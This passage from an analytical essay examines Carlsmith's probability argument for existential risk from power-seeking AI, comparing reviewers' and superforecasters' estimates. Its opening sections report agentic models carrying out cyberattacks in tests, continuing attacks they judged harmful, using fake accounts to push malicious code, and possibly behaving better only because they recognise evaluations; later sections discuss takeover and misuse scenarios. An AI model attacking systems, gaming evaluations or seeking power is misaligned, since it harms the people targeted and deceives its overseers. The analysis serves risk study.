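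The OpenAI trend could mean that greater skill brings more misconduct. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate of zero may reflect a lack of ability more than restraint. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody was there. The Claude results suggest that greater skill doesn't always bring more misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is at least as good at cybersecurity tasks as Mythos 5. If its restraint is genuine, a buyer can get a model with that ability that doesn't carry out the attacks.

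Such attacks seem to be rare outside these conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no case as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. Most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for an attack, so the search doesn't show how often agents attack when they have one. Still, the contrast with 9 of 43 runs suggests that a hard task, open internet access and missing safeguards matter a great deal.

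The newer Claude models' restraint may not be genuine, however, because they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Such awareness appears to be growing. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 60% to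 0.3% would remain if the model believed the job was real.

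## How much the usefulness premise changes estimates of catastrophic risk

Agents that rarely misbehave can still do great harm if people use them everywhere, so the danger depends partly on how useful they are. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He put 65% on people being able to build APS systems by 2070, 80% on strong incentives to build them, 40% on alignment difficulty, 65% on damaging power-seeking, 40% on humanity losing power and 95% on that loss being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying them gives

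0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. He asked readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Changing only the incentives premise

The other five probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so the total is 6.4% times the probability of strong incentives. The total is 6.4% if that probability is 100%, 2.6% if it is 40%, and 1.3% if it is 20%.

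Becoming certain that agents are indispensable therefore adds only 1.3 percentage points to Carlsmith's estimate, while concluding that substitutes will probably outcompete them removes almost four. The increase is smaller because Carlsmith already thought strong incentives to build agents were likely. He gave alignment difficulty a lower probability, so certainty about that premise would raise the total further, to 12.8%.

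Lowering the estimate from 80% to 20% would take a great deal of evidence, though. Carlsmith expects non-agentic systems to play a key role in the economy whether or not the premise is true. By "false" he means a world in which systems that lack planning or strategic awareness are "basically the only game in town". Even with an excellent hurricane predictor and a cheap workflow for insurance claims, there could still be strong incentives to build APS systems for other tasks. Someone who doubts the premise would also need non-agentic substitutes for running companies, planning military campaigns and directing research.

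In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change of mind about usefulness alone can't explain the increase. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides his argument into the claim that advanced AI will be agentic, which covers the first two premises, and the claim that agents will disempower humanity, which covers the rest. On his 2021 figures, the first claim has a probability of 52% and the second 9.9%. If he had become certain of the first claim and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to 9.9%, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the argument.

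### What reviewers and forecasters assigned

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's draft, and he published their probabilities and main objections in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Carlsmith gives the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

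The table compares his probabilities with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, Thorstad and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 0.5% |
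| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 30% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters and Lifland agree about incentives, but Lifland's overall estimate is thirty times the superforecasters'. They thought people would probably want APS systems, and the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that these systems would be hard to align. But the superforecasters expected people to prevent most of the damage and recover from the rest. Their 40% for the last premise partly reflects an ethical judgement about how bad a world run by AI would be. If it were Carlsmith's 95% instead, the product of their median estimates for the premises would still be only 0.5%.

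Eleven of the twelve reviewers gave a figure for incentives. The median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. Four reviewers chose exactly 80%, and their overall risk estimates ranged from 0.4% to 3.5%. Three chose 50%, and their overall estimates were 9%, 2% and less than 0.001%. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo gave the highest figure, 90%, and Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%. So one can infer rather little about a reviewer's overall estimate from their figure for incentives.

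Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 20%. According to the summary of his review, he wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness the argument requires. That is reasonable, since it is hard to say whether a coding agent's knowledge of data centres counts as strategic awareness. But his doubt about incentives lowers his total estimate far less than his 0.1% on alignment difficulty does. If he had given Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, his total would have risen only from 0.00002% to 0.00009%.

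Thorstad's 2026 paper also challenges the reasons for expecting misaligned power-seeking, not the claims about incentives. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid taking badly specified goals literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that models understand morality, but weak evidence about how they will act, since Mythos 5 often continued an attack that it said, when asked, would harm a real person.

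Among the other reviewers who gave low estimates, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team suggested that demand for machine learning might slow, but it has since grown enormously. An anonymous computer scientist hesitated over the definition of an APS system. None of the published summaries of the reviews with low estimates mentions a specific substitute that would make agents unnecessary.

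Soares gave no separate figure for incentives. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low, and the table of reviews lists his own estimate as over 77%. He worried that breaking an argument into many steps lowers estimates, because people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain. If someone assigns 90% to each of six steps, the total is 53%, but if each step should be 99%, the total should be 94%. Similarly, if strong incentives are close to inevitable, cautiously assigning them 80% unjustifiably lowers the estimated risk by about a fifth. Because splitting a claim into steps can also expose doubts that a single number would hide, it makes sense to estimate the risk both ways and compare the results.

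### Why the forecasters' medians don't multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' separate figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. The mismatch isn't a mistake, because the forecasts are medians, and multiplying medians generally doesn't give the median of the products.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of an argument's two premises. Anna gives 90% and 10%, Ben gives 10% and 90%, and Carla gives 10% for both. Multiplying each person's probabilities gives an overall estimate of 9% for Anna and Ben and 1% for Carla, so the median overall estimate is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. That matches only Carla's estimate, because only she gave the median probability for both premises.

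Some superforecasters' overall estimates also differed from the product of the probabilities they gave for each premise. In the first round, one gave six probabilities that multiply to about 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%. That forecaster may not have assumed the earlier premises when judging the later ones, or may have distrusted the multiplication. The survey included a question about this problem.

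Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. Neither side's doubts were mainly about the usefulness of agents, so a better case for or against non-agentic substitutes would do little to settle their disagreement.

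### When one premise changes the others

Varying one premise and holding the rest still leaves out two effects, which pull in opposite directions.

A catastrophe could happen even if incentives to build APS systems were weak. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, for example, or deploy one by accident. For this reason, Carlsmith calls the product of his six premises' probabilities a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six.

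A shorter version of his argument gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It leaves out the incentives premise and puts alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40%, because without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to use. If 35% is the average of the two cases, and *x* is the probability of alignment difficulty when incentives are weak, then

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x* = 0.35

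so *x* is 15%. Carlsmith's figures are round, so anything from about 3% to 28% would fit. Taking 15%, and leaving the later premises alone, the risk is 6.4% with strong incentives and 2.4% without them. Reducing the chance of strong incentives from 80% to 20% then lowers the total from 5.6% to 3.2%, which is a much smaller fall than the one from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Because of the second effect, substitutes reduce risk by more than they would if they only made the premise less likely. Even partial substitution, which leaves the premise true, can reduce risk. For example, armies might want strategic agents while hospitals and insurers managed with predictors and fixed workflows. There would then be fewer agents to seek power and fewer places where agents already had it. If good substitutes halved both the chance of strong incentives to build agents, to 40%, and the chance that power-seeking leads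 to disempowerment, to 20%, Carlsmith's total would fall to a quarter of its original value, or 1.3%.

Usefulness also affects the later premises, because non-agentic substitutes make it easier to refuse a system that looks risky, even after somebody has built it. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines in return for food, but would seize power if they saw that it would get them more food. He argues that it would be very hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. The temptation to release them would be much weaker if an ordinary program could also design the vaccine.

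### Whether a few agents would be enough

Fewer agents may not mean much less risk if a handful of reckless builders could cause the disaster. Carlsmith expects more and more groups to become able to build APS systems, some of them overconfident or simply willing to gamble. If *n* groups each have an independent chance *q* of releasing a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

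With 100 groups and a 2% chance each, the overall risk is 87%. If substitutes persuade half of the groups to do without agents, it falls only to 64%. With 10 groups the risk is 18%, and halving the number of groups nearly halves it. Substitutes therefore reduce the risk by a larger proportion if few groups can build such systems. The anonymous software engineer expected that few could, and objected to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change because far more people can emit carbon than could build an APS system.

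The groups that give up agents will probably be the careful ones. Suppose 90 of the 100 groups are cautious and 10 are reckless. If every cautious group switches to a predictor, the number of groups using agents falls by 90%, but all 10 reckless groups still use them. Lifland thought Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem led people to underestimate this difficulty. It focuses attention on whether particular systems will cause a disaster, but safety requires that nobody release a system that can.

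However, a dangerous agent could be released without people losing control of the world to it. Carlsmith expects APS systems to appear among a wide variety of other AI systems, and those other systems might help people manage the risk. A predictor could flag suspicious money transfers, and a fixed program could limit how much computing power one customer may rent. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected correction to be fairly easy unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He put the probability of the incentives premise at 80%, as Carlsmith did, but the probability of disempowerment at 20%. The summary of his review cites cybersecurity, control over computing power, and help from AI.

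But plentiful non-agentic AI could also help a rogue agent. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system might find automated infrastructure easier to use than infrastructure that depends on people. A factory run by programs would fill a fraudulent order that a human foreman might have questioned. The effect on risk therefore depends on what the non-agentic systems do. Monitors and access controls help defenders, while automated factories and laboratories might help whoever gains control of them.

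The risk also depends on how people build agents. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, who suggested the example of an automated chief executive to Carlsmith, asked for a clearer distinction between a single system that plans and a large collection of systems that plans only as a whole. He was more optimistic about the collection, and Carlsmith agreed. If power-seeking arises from how the parts interact, companies and governments are a better guide than human evolution, and keeping people involved at certain points looks more promising. But Carlsmith replied that much of the useful thinking might still happen inside parts that nobody understands.

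This kind of partial substitution doesn't affect the incentives premise, since a company made of simpler systems can still be an APS system. It would instead lower the probability of the alignment difficulty premise. Garfinkel put that premise at 15%, for this reason and several others. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 15% lowers his total from 5.1% to 1.9%.

### Catastrophe without agents, and misuse

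These figures cover only misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people and those caused by misalignment without power-seeking. Lifland estimated a 35% to 40% chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind involving AI, compared with 30% for scenarios that fit the six premises.

A non-agentic system could contribute to a catastrophe if people supplied the planning. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had no goals, but it damaged Iranian centrifuges after its makers chose the target and planned the operation. A far more capable AI tool could help a government find weaknesses in every rival's networks, or help a small group design a pathogen. This danger could also arrive earlier than a takeover by agents, since the system would need advanced capability but not agentic planning or strategic awareness.

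Replacing agents with tools might therefore exchange one risk for another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a similar tradeoff for agents that surpass people at all intellectual work. A misaligned agent of this kind may take control for itself. Making it reliably do what its operators want reduces that risk, but it could then help them take control of everyone else. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier, but that it is possible in principle to reduce one risk without increasing the other.

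Like an obedient agent, a tool with no goals won't pursue a plot of its own, but it also has no values that might lead it to refuse a request. If someone asks a predictor which mutation would make a virus spread faster, only its guardrail can prevent an answer. But people still have to act on a tool's advice, which is a safeguard. A general who wants to stage a coup needs thousands of soldiers to follow orders, and some may refuse, whereas obedient agents could let him do it with far fewer people. A tool therefore seems less open to misuse than an equally capable and fully obedient agent, at least for plots that need many people. For a pathogen that three people could make in a laboratory, the difference may be small.

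If substitutes lowered the risk from misaligned agents from 5.1% to 1.3%, an increase of 3.8 points in the risk of catastrophic misuse would cancel the gain. Nobody has a good estimate of how substitutes would change the risk of misuse, and they could lower it, since people can misuse agents too. The two risks are also connected. The anonymous computer scientist complained that Carlsmith's framing neglects this connection, and thought that misuse might provide the early warnings that lead people to correct other problems.

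### A forecast that has partly come true

In 2021, strong incentives to build APS systems were still a prediction. By late 2026, companies were selling agents widely, and many users were letting them work without approving each step. This should raise the probability of the premise, though not to 100%.

Suppose, for illustration, that such wide use by 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if the premise is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Starting from Carlsmith's 80%, the updated probability is

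(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

and his total rises from 5.1% to 5.9%. The 30% allows for the possibility that today's demand is only for planning. Most agents in use write software, which requires little strategic awareness, and the agents that run real shops have mostly lost money. Someone who thinks those products reveal almost nothing about systems that plan around power should use a figure closer to 90%, and would then hardly update at all.

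A new and cheaper substitute might still displace agents in the 2030s. That would reduce the number in use from then on, but the premise could still be true. It covers the whole period up to 2070, so a few years of strong incentives to build APS systems before the substitute arrived could be enough to satisfy it.

Early use of agents also gives people experience with their failures. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that power-seeking would ever cause a trillion dollars of damage was that he expected smaller incidents to come first, and people might respond to them. The attack on a real software project in July 2026 was such an incident. If it and others like it led developers to make agents safer, the probability of damaging power-seeking might fall from 65% to 55%. That alone would offset a rise in the probability of the incentives premise from 80% to about 95%. But if the newer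 models have only learned to recognise tests, the probability of damaging power-seeking would not fall, and developers might wrongly believe they had fixed the problem.
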